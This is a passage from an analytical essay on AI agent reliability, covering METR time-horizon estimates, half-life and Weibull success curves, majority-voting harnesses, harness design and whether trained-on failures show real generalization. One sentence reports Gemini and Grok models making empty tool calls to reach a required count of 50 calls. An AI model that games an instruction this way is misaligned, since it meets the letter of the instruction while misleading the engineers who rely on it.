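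Progress on ordinary work seems to have been slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on work inside OpenAI grew much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

### How exact the horizons are

Early reports gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its calculation. A term in the formula had penalized steep curves, which lengthened the best models' 50% horizons and shortened every model's 80% horizon. Removing the term lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to just under 12 hours and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 10 minutes.

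Even the corrected number is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. A handful of tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

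The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changing them all by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

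### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed length of time, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

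This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's data well with only one parameter for each agent, perhaps because longer tasks contain more subtasks that the agent could fail. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks.

The model can be tested against METR's figures. It implies that the horizon at a success rate *s* is *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it, whatever the agent's error rate.

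None of the models in METR's table reaches 32%. Most are below 20%, and Opus 4.6 is at 10%. Success rates drop earlier than the half-life model predicts, then decline more slowly.

The analyst Gus Hamilton therefore fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, which researchers use to study how long machines or patients survive. It adds an exponent:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

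When *κ* is 1, this curve is Ord's model. When *κ* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks. METR also tried this curve, and its results for Opus 4.6 correspond to a *κ* of about 0.5. But the curve predicted success on unseen tasks only about as well as METR's usual one, so it isn't clear from the data which shape is right.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models, although a constant risk per minute would give a 30-minute task 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one.

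### Why the 80% horizon is so short

A short 80% horizon is what one would expect if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose Ord's model is right about every single task, but there are two kinds. On half of all tasks the agent has a half-life of 100 hours, and on the other half it has a half-life of one hour. Its average success on tasks of length *t* hours is

$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t/100} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-t}.$$

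In this example, the agent's average success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take 44 minutes and to 50% on tasks that take 4 hours 54 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 15% of its 50% horizon. The real figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are close to these. The agent begins to fail hard tasks that take less than an hour, which pulls its average below 80%. The average then stays near 50% over a wide range of task lengths because the agent still succeeds at the easy tasks.

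Repeated runs provide a more direct check. METR tested GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, its chance of success on each task would have been between 40% and 63%, so six runs would all have had the same result on fewer than one task in ten, rather than on about two thirds.

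This also weakens another explanation for the shape of the curve, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a job. That may well happen, since Wang and colleagues found that fatal errors in their sample tended to come early. But if it were the only cause, repeated runs of the same task would still have mixed results. Instead, GPT-5 mostly either succeeded consistently or failed consistently on a given task, and the time a person needed for the task was a poor predictor of which would happen.

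Part of the shortfall comes from noise in METR's measurements of human time rather than from differences between tasks. About 80% of single attempts by professionals fall within a factor of three of the true length, so some tasks in the "one-hour" group take 20 minutes and others three hours. Mixing them flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon.

METR estimated the effect of noise by adding more of it to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and projecting the trend back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the 80% horizon from 10% of the 50% horizon to between 17% and 23%, depending on the curve and the choice of tasks. METR stresses how uncertain such projections are. On these figures, noise accounts for at most about three fifths of the gap between 10% and Ord's 32%.

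Failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimate. METR's usual curve assumes almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds or minutes, so an occasional failure there makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes.

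*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post that also starts from differences in difficulty, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and hard tasks lower average success more than easy ones raise it. But a tenfold error is hard to reconcile with METR's checks. Some of them averaged the success rate over all tasks of similar length, including hard ones, and the 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 still differed by only about a factor of two between methods.

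### The same task and the next task

The Princeton and METR results are compatible if improvement mostly changes which tasks an agent does inconsistently. When a model gets better, it starts to complete some tasks it always failed before, though not every time, and some tasks it used to complete only sometimes become routine. Its reliability will therefore rise for users who keep giving it the same work, but users who give each new model harder work may find it as unpredictable as before.

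Six of METR's public tasks show this happening. They are the ones that Claude Opus 4.5 did not complete on every attempt.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Recovering a formula from data | 0% | 83% |
| Running a model on programming contests | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how performance scales | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |
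| A local research question | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 was more consistent than Opus 4.5 on all three tasks where Opus 4.5 had been inconsistent, but it was slightly inconsistent on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out tasks that Opus 4.5 had already mastered, where Opus 4.6 could only have done worse.

METR's comparison of curves for models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 gives broader support. A single slope *β* for all the models made better predictions about tasks left out of the fit than a separate slope for each model. As far as these data show, newer models do not lose reliability any more gradually as tasks approach the limit of their ability. The limit has moved, but the 80% horizon has stayed at roughly the same fraction of the 50% horizon.

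With the single slope, that fraction is about 19%. The table shows what this implies for a one-hour task as a model's 50% horizon grows, next to the prediction of Ord's model.

| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task, METR's curve with one slope | Success on a one-hour task, Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 85% | 92% |
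| 16 hours | 91% | 96% |
| 32 hours | 95% | 98% |

Each doubling of an agent's 50% horizon makes it more reliable on a given task, but the gains are slower on METR's curve than under Ord's model. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 69 hours under Ord's model and about 240 hours on METR's curve. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 69 hours in roughly five months and 240 hours in roughly eleven.

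Both dates are probably too optimistic, because neither curve accounts for occasional failures on trivial tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. People also fail on trivial tasks, at a rate between one in 200 and one in 100 according to research METR cites.

Greater capability can therefore make an agent reliable at a particular job without anyone working on reliability, provided the job stays the same. It is less clear that capability helps people tell which jobs the agent will do reliably. A travel company can't judge this from task length, since GPT-5 always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others. The company also can't rely on the agent's own confidence if the agent is like the most accurate one on Princeton's tracker, which was only slightly more likely to be more confident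 after a success than after a failure.

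## Whether the failures can be patched

If a travel company's agent mishandles some bookings, the company's engineers can add an instruction, a tool or a check for each kind of failure they find, without waiting for a stronger model. If a few dozen of these patches made the agent dependable, its failures would have been small gaps in an otherwise sound ability. But the patches would only be compensating for an ability the model lacks if the agent kept failing in new ways.

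Repairing one failure can't show which of these is true, because engineers can repair almost any failure once they know about it. Four tests give better evidence.

| Test | Sign of a patchable failure | Sign of a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Do the failures form a short list? | A few kinds account for most of them | Most are of kinds that turn up only once or twice |
| Is the fix narrow? | One rule, tool or check ends the trouble | The fix works only by doing most of the task for the model |
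| Does it hold on variants that developers never trained on? | The agent copes with new names, wording and layouts | The failure returns when such details change |
| Do new failures appear as fast as engineers fix old ones? | Finding the next failure takes more and more effort | Finding the next failure is as easy as finding the last |

Suppose an agent overlooks an airline's rule against changing basic economy tickets, and adding one line to its instructions fixes the problem. If the agent also applies the rule when a customer calls the ticket "the cheapest kind", the small fix works beyond the original wording. If the engineers have to add a line for every way of describing the ticket, they are interpreting the customers' words for the agent.

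The tests can also give conflicting results. Every fix may be narrow and hold up well while new failures keep appearing elsewhere. A general conclusion about agents therefore depends most on how fast new failures appear. That rate is also the hardest thing to measure, because measuring it takes several generations of models.

### Handing exact steps to code

Claude solved Sotala's sliding puzzle once it wrote a search program instead of moving the pieces around in text. When a step follows an exact rule, ordinary code can carry it out, or at least check it.

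In a typical case quoted by Willison (2026), the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley wanted a coding agent to use a particular library for diagnostics. A written instruction worked only some of the time, and the agent would still have ignored a reworded one at times. Huntley instead wrote a short program that runs whenever the agent tries to save its changes to the project. If the changes bypass the library, the program blocks them and sends the agent a reminder. Compliance then became "ten out of ten".

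That is one engineer's experience, not a measured trial, but it is easy to believe because the program stops the agent from saving any change that the program detects as breaking the rule. The model's recall is no better than before. The program also looks only for direct calls to certain modules, so it would miss a violation that took another form. Many of a travel agent's instructions can't be stated exactly, and no short program can check, for example, whether a hotel is quiet enough for someone who sleeps badly.

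A check can also enforce the wrong thing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in software agents: an incomplete description of the task, a mismatch between the test environment and the real one, and an unreliable checker. A better harness can reduce all three without changing the model, but progress on one doesn't fix another. For example, a perfect check that the ticket matches the traveler's request won't help if the traveler forgot to mention a meeting at five.

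### The arithmetic of voting

Many steps are too loosely defined to write as code but small enough for a model to get right nearly every time. The harness can send each one to the model as a separate request, and do so more than once.

Suppose it asks three times and takes the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority fails when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability

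$$e_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3.$$

With *e* at 1%, this is about 0.03%. The number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to about 2,300, for three times the cost.

The gain depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the model always errs on 0.5% of steps, and has a 0.5% chance of a random error on each of the others. Its error rate on a single try is still about 1%. But on the steps where it always errs, all three tries give the same wrong answer, so voting can remove only the random errors.

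| Answers per step | Steps at a 50% success rate, all errors independent | Steps at a 50% success rate, model always errs on 0.5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | about 2,300 | 136 |
| 5 | about 70,000 | 138 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 138 |

Voting can even make errors more likely. If the model gets a certain step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, a majority vote of three attempts gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of nine gets it wrong 73% of the time.

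### A million steps without an error

The best case for voting so far is an experiment in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It used the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The thinking models in Apple's study had failed with about ten disks.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-thinking OpenAI model. Each request contained the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the current position and the previous move. The model had to reply with one move and the resulting position. The harness discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long replies were a sign of confusion. About 1 in 10 replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 short replies.

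Instead of taking a fixed number of votes, the harness kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With *p* at 99.9%, a lead of two votes leaves about one error in a million steps and only a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three leaves about one error in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so the number of votes needed per step grows very slowly as the task gets longer.

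With a required lead of three, the system made every move correctly. Most of its errors were close to independent. In an earlier trial, the experimenters ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong in both runs.

One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top and made an illegal move. But those answers gave different resulting positions, and the harness counted only exact matches as the same answer, so the votes for wrong answers were split. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

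For this puzzle, the experiment strongly supports the view that models fail through slips in execution. A generic change to the harness extended the model's run from at most a few hundred moves to over a million, while the model's abilities stayed the same. But the experimenters supplied the procedure and divided the task into steps. They acknowledge that they tested execution and not what they call insight, the ability to come up with a plan.

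In a smaller experiment, instances of the same model proposed ways to split a multiplication problem, voted on the proposals and then solved the parts. With enough votes, this system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of pairs of six-digit numbers. Multiplication splits neatly into parts, but it is much less clear how to divide a job like finding out why a website is losing customers.

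### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Step-by-step voting worked much less well when Pushkin and Abbé tried it in March 2026 on Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed on a few particular moves more than half the time. The table gives o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs, along with those of LEAD, the researchers' own method.

| Pieces of each color | Moves needed | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
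|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting got a small, weak model through a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi but couldn't get a stronger one through 195 moves of Checkers Jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, so the right answer was always well ahead. On a few moves in Checkers Jumping, the most common answer was wrong, so adding votes made that answer more likely to win.

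The model usually chose the right move but failed because it made a small error in writing the new position, leaving out one red piece from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that giving every piece its own label might help, as the numbered disks seem to in the Towers of Hanoi. They haven't tried this, and if it worked, it would be a very narrow patch.

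LEAD takes a more general approach. It first samples several independent answers for the next move from the model and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, it samples predictions of eight moves in a row, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then counts the rest as votes on the next move until one answer leads by three.

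Changing the starting point helps because a move's difficulty can depend on where the reply begins. With 15 pieces of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when that move came first in its reply, 74% of the time when the reply began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier. The model could evidently make the move, and its consistent failure came from how the harness had isolated the step. When Pushkin and Abbé stopped pooling answers from different starting points, o4-mini's success with 13 pieces fell to zero.

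Splitting a task into the smallest possible steps therefore protects the model from its old mistakes, but it can also make the next move harder by hiding the earlier moves.

LEAD also has limits. With it, o4-mini used about seven million tokens to solve the 13-piece puzzle, nearly five times as many as with plain voting. A new failure also appeared once an old one was fixed. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave the same wrong answer in every first-round vote, so LEAD would have accepted the error without further checks. The researchers got around this by raising the number of first-round votes from 17 to 70, and succeeded in 80% of runs.

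Lee's proposal to restart runs that seem to be going badly wouldn't help with errors that a model makes every time. Since different models have trouble with different moves, it might be better to let several models vote, which would leave only the errors they share.

### What the model intends and what the harness does

Some failures call for repairs to the harness because the harness caused them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Amazon's account of the intent-execution gap, describes two directions in which the gap can occur. The harness may do something other than what the model intended, and the model may get a misleading report of what the harness did.

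To deal with the first problem, their own harness, Simple Strands Agent, rejects an edit and asks for a more exact one if the text to be replaced occurs in several places or is only part of a line. For the second problem, it returns a list of the changed lines after every successful edit. Amazon Science explains that this list isn't enough without the rejections, because the model sees a bad edit only after it has been made. The model then has to repair the damage, while the record of the mistake takes up space in its context.

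Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models in this harness and compared the results with published scores on four programming benchmarks. Their results matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases. Four of the other five cases were on a benchmark whose files accidentally included later versions of the programs, which can raise a model's score by up to 6.9%.

This shows that a simple harness can match the published scores of many models without being tuned to each benchmark. It also suggests that when others get lower scores from the same models, the cause is often a clumsy harness. But most published scores come from the companies that made the models, which presumably used good harnesses too. Matching those scores doesn't explain why models fail the remaining tasks, and those failures may have little connection to the quality of the editing tools.

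Computing resources also affect whether agents succeed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, removing the limits on time and memory raised success rates by roughly 5% to 10%. Agents usually solved a few tasks on which they had nearly always run out of time before. Someone who read only the original scores might have blamed those failures on poor reasoning.

Most of the harness was the same for every model, but some fixes were specific to certain models. Claude models tended to think for too long before checking anything, and telling them to make at least 50 tool calls helped. Gemini and Grok models took the same instruction literally and made empty calls to reach the number. Most models worked better when they could see line numbers in a file, but Grok 4.20 confused the numbers with the text. According to Amazon Science, many such fixes help newer models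 less or even make them worse, so engineers have to keep revising them.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such mismatches by running four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses. The study covered six benchmarks and more than 52,000 runs, including some with other systems. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the task. OpenCode did best on average, but not with every model. Some pairings completed more runs on one benchmark, and fewer on another, than the averages for their model and harness would predict.

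They also separated two kinds of failure. An agent can finish normally but give a wrong answer, or it can crash, stop too early or submit something the benchmark can't grade. An ordinary score counts both as failures, although an engineer would look for their causes in different places. Neither kind proves where the fault lies. For instance, a harness that hides an error message may lead an agent to finish normally with a wrong answer.

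For these reasons, it can be hard to tell whether a harness fix supplies an ability or only lets the model use one it has. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the distinction is blurred from the start because companies train their models with particular harnesses. A model that does badly in an unfamiliar harness may lack only practice with it. This could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on *ARC-AGI-3* with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

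### Training on the failures

Developers can also train a model on examples of what it got wrong. Whether that counts as a patch depends on how far the improvement extends beyond those examples.

Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* quotes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that found evidence of both memorization and more general learning. They trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where each character either always tells the truth or always lies. The models became almost perfect on the puzzles they had trained on but struggled with slight variations, which suggests memorization. But the training also consistently improved their performance on new puzzles. So a model can both memorize examples and learn something more general from them, and its score on those examples won't show how much of each it has done.

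The obvious way to find out is to test models on variants of a problem. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with natural variations of simple problems. Because the problems are simple, difficulty can't explain why a model solves one version and fails another. But variants are a fair test only until developers train on them too, which they could easily do because a program can produce thousands.

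### What a repaired failure proves

Sotala thinks that once developers know about a failure, a later model's success on it is "zero evidence" that the model can generalize. The original failures are informative because nobody had prepared the models for them. After publication, a developer can train the next model on those tasks, and it will pass whether or not it generalizes any better.

This is a good argument for discounting such successes, but "zero" is too strong. Suppose a model that generalizes well would certainly pass, and a model that doesn't would pass only if its developer had trained it on the task. If developers train on the task 80% of the time, a pass is 1.25 times as likely from the model that generalizes, which is hardly any evidence. If they train on it 10% of the time, a pass is ten times as likely. A famous puzzle is probably close to the first case, but a company is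 much less likely to have trained a model on federal agents who investigate a haunted hospital.

Another weakness of the claim is that if each new failure counts against the models and no repaired failure counts in their favor, no amount of progress on known failures could change the conclusion. Sotala partly avoids this problem by naming a result that would matter. If generalization again improved with model size as fast as it once did, Sotala would take more seriously the idea that larger models alone could lead to general intelligence. That condition is fair, but it leaves open how to measure generalization without a list of known failures.

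One participant in the discussion argues for tests that change every time someone runs them, since questions from any fixed test end up in training data. The participant admits, though, to not knowing a principled way to decide what counts as new for a model trained on so much of what people have written. Another method is to keep the questions secret. Sotala quotes someone who wrote ten logic puzzles and kept them private. DeepSeek's model scored two on them, and o3-mini scored three. Private questions are less likely to leak, but ten are too few to measure gradual progress.

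A better test would collect fresh failures for every new model by a fixed procedure. The same kind of people would spend the same number of hours looking for tasks that most people find easy and the model gets wrong, and they would record every task they tried, including those it got right. If they needed 20 attempts to find a failure in one model and 400 in its successor, failures of that kind would have become 20 times rarer. If they always needed about 20, Sotala would be right that developers had only been fixing examples. No company could train for the test in advance, because the questions wouldn't exist yet.

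Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, used part of this procedure. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organizers rejected any that a leading model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%. By February 2026 the best score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

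Scores were low at the start partly because the organizers had kept only questions that models failed. The later rise shows that many of those failures did not last, but it doesn't show why, since the questions had by then been known for a year. It would be more useful to know what share of proposed questions the organizers had to reject, and how that share would change if they started again with today's models. *Humanity's First Exam* is closer to Sotala's concern because its questions are easy for people. If Kelly and colleagues repeated their search for every new generation of models and published how long each search took, they would come close to the test needed to settle the dispute.

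### Failures that nobody fixed one by one

The main reply to Sotala is that whole classes of failure have disappeared without anyone listing them. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, though developers had introduced thinking to improve models on hard problems in general. Early models failed at disguised planning problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the ones that Corrêa and colleagues gave it. They had written those problems themselves, so no developer could have trained on them individually.

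Participants in the discussion of Sotala's essay had already seen this happen on a smaller scale. One had searched for the strongest concrete examples of tasks that language models couldn't generalize to, and found four months later that newer models were much better at them. The participant added that people often present a failure as proof of a permanent limit, but the next models overcome it within months. Sotala also grants that newer models ran into these failures less often than older ones.

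The reply has a gap because companies publish little about their training data. A developer may not have trained on Corrêa and colleagues' problems but could still have trained on thousands of other planning problems, with and without disguises. That would be broader than fixing a listed failure and narrower than a general improvement in reasoning. There is no sharp line between the two, since a patch that covered every kind of puzzle anyone can generate would start to look like teaching a model to reason about puzzles.

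General training can also make a model worse at something. One participant played chess against several of OpenAI's models. The thinking model o4-mini allowed checkmate within the first six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 reasonable moves before it lost track of the board. These were single games, so the difference may be only bad luck. But a list of the failures that training fixed would leave out any new ones it introduced.

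### Whether a long tail is a gap in itself

Suppose general training and patches together remove all the common failures but leave thousands of rare ones. Each is minor, and engineers could fix any one of them in an afternoon.

Rare kinds of failure can still add up to a large total. Suppose an agent has 1,000 kinds of failure, where the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Fixing the ten most common removes 39% of all failures. It takes 100 fixes to remove 69%, and 500 to remove 91%. The later fixes are also harder to make, because engineers have to see a failure before they can fix it. An agent that fails on 1% of bookings has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test bookings without an error, and each kind of failure behind that 1% may be far too rare to show up in a test.

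There is a strong argument that such a tail is a capability gap, even though no single failure in it is. A good human assistant also meets situations that no instructions cover, such as an airport that closes halfway through a trip or a passport with a misspelled name, and works out what to do in most of them. Sotala similarly describes general intelligence as the ability to recognize that a situation is new and adapt to it. An agent that needs a separate patch for every such case lacks that ability, however easy the patches are to make.

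The opposing argument is that everyone has a long tail of failures, and people don't notice their own. One of Sotala's readers compared the models' odd mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people with good eyesight. On this account, the mistakes seem baffling because they involve text and nobody has grown up with them. Sotala answered that the mistakes seemed to be part of how the models reason rather than odd exceptions, but called this a strong intuition and not a rigorous argument.

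The two sides would expect different results from fixing some of the rare failures. If the failures share a cause, a change that removes some of them should also reduce others it didn't target. For example, most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from visual errors, so better visual perception might fix hundreds of apparently unrelated failures. If the failures have separate causes, each fix will leave the rest unchanged. Researchers could test this by fixing a random half of a collection of known failures, through training or the harness, and measuring whether the agent also improves on the other half.
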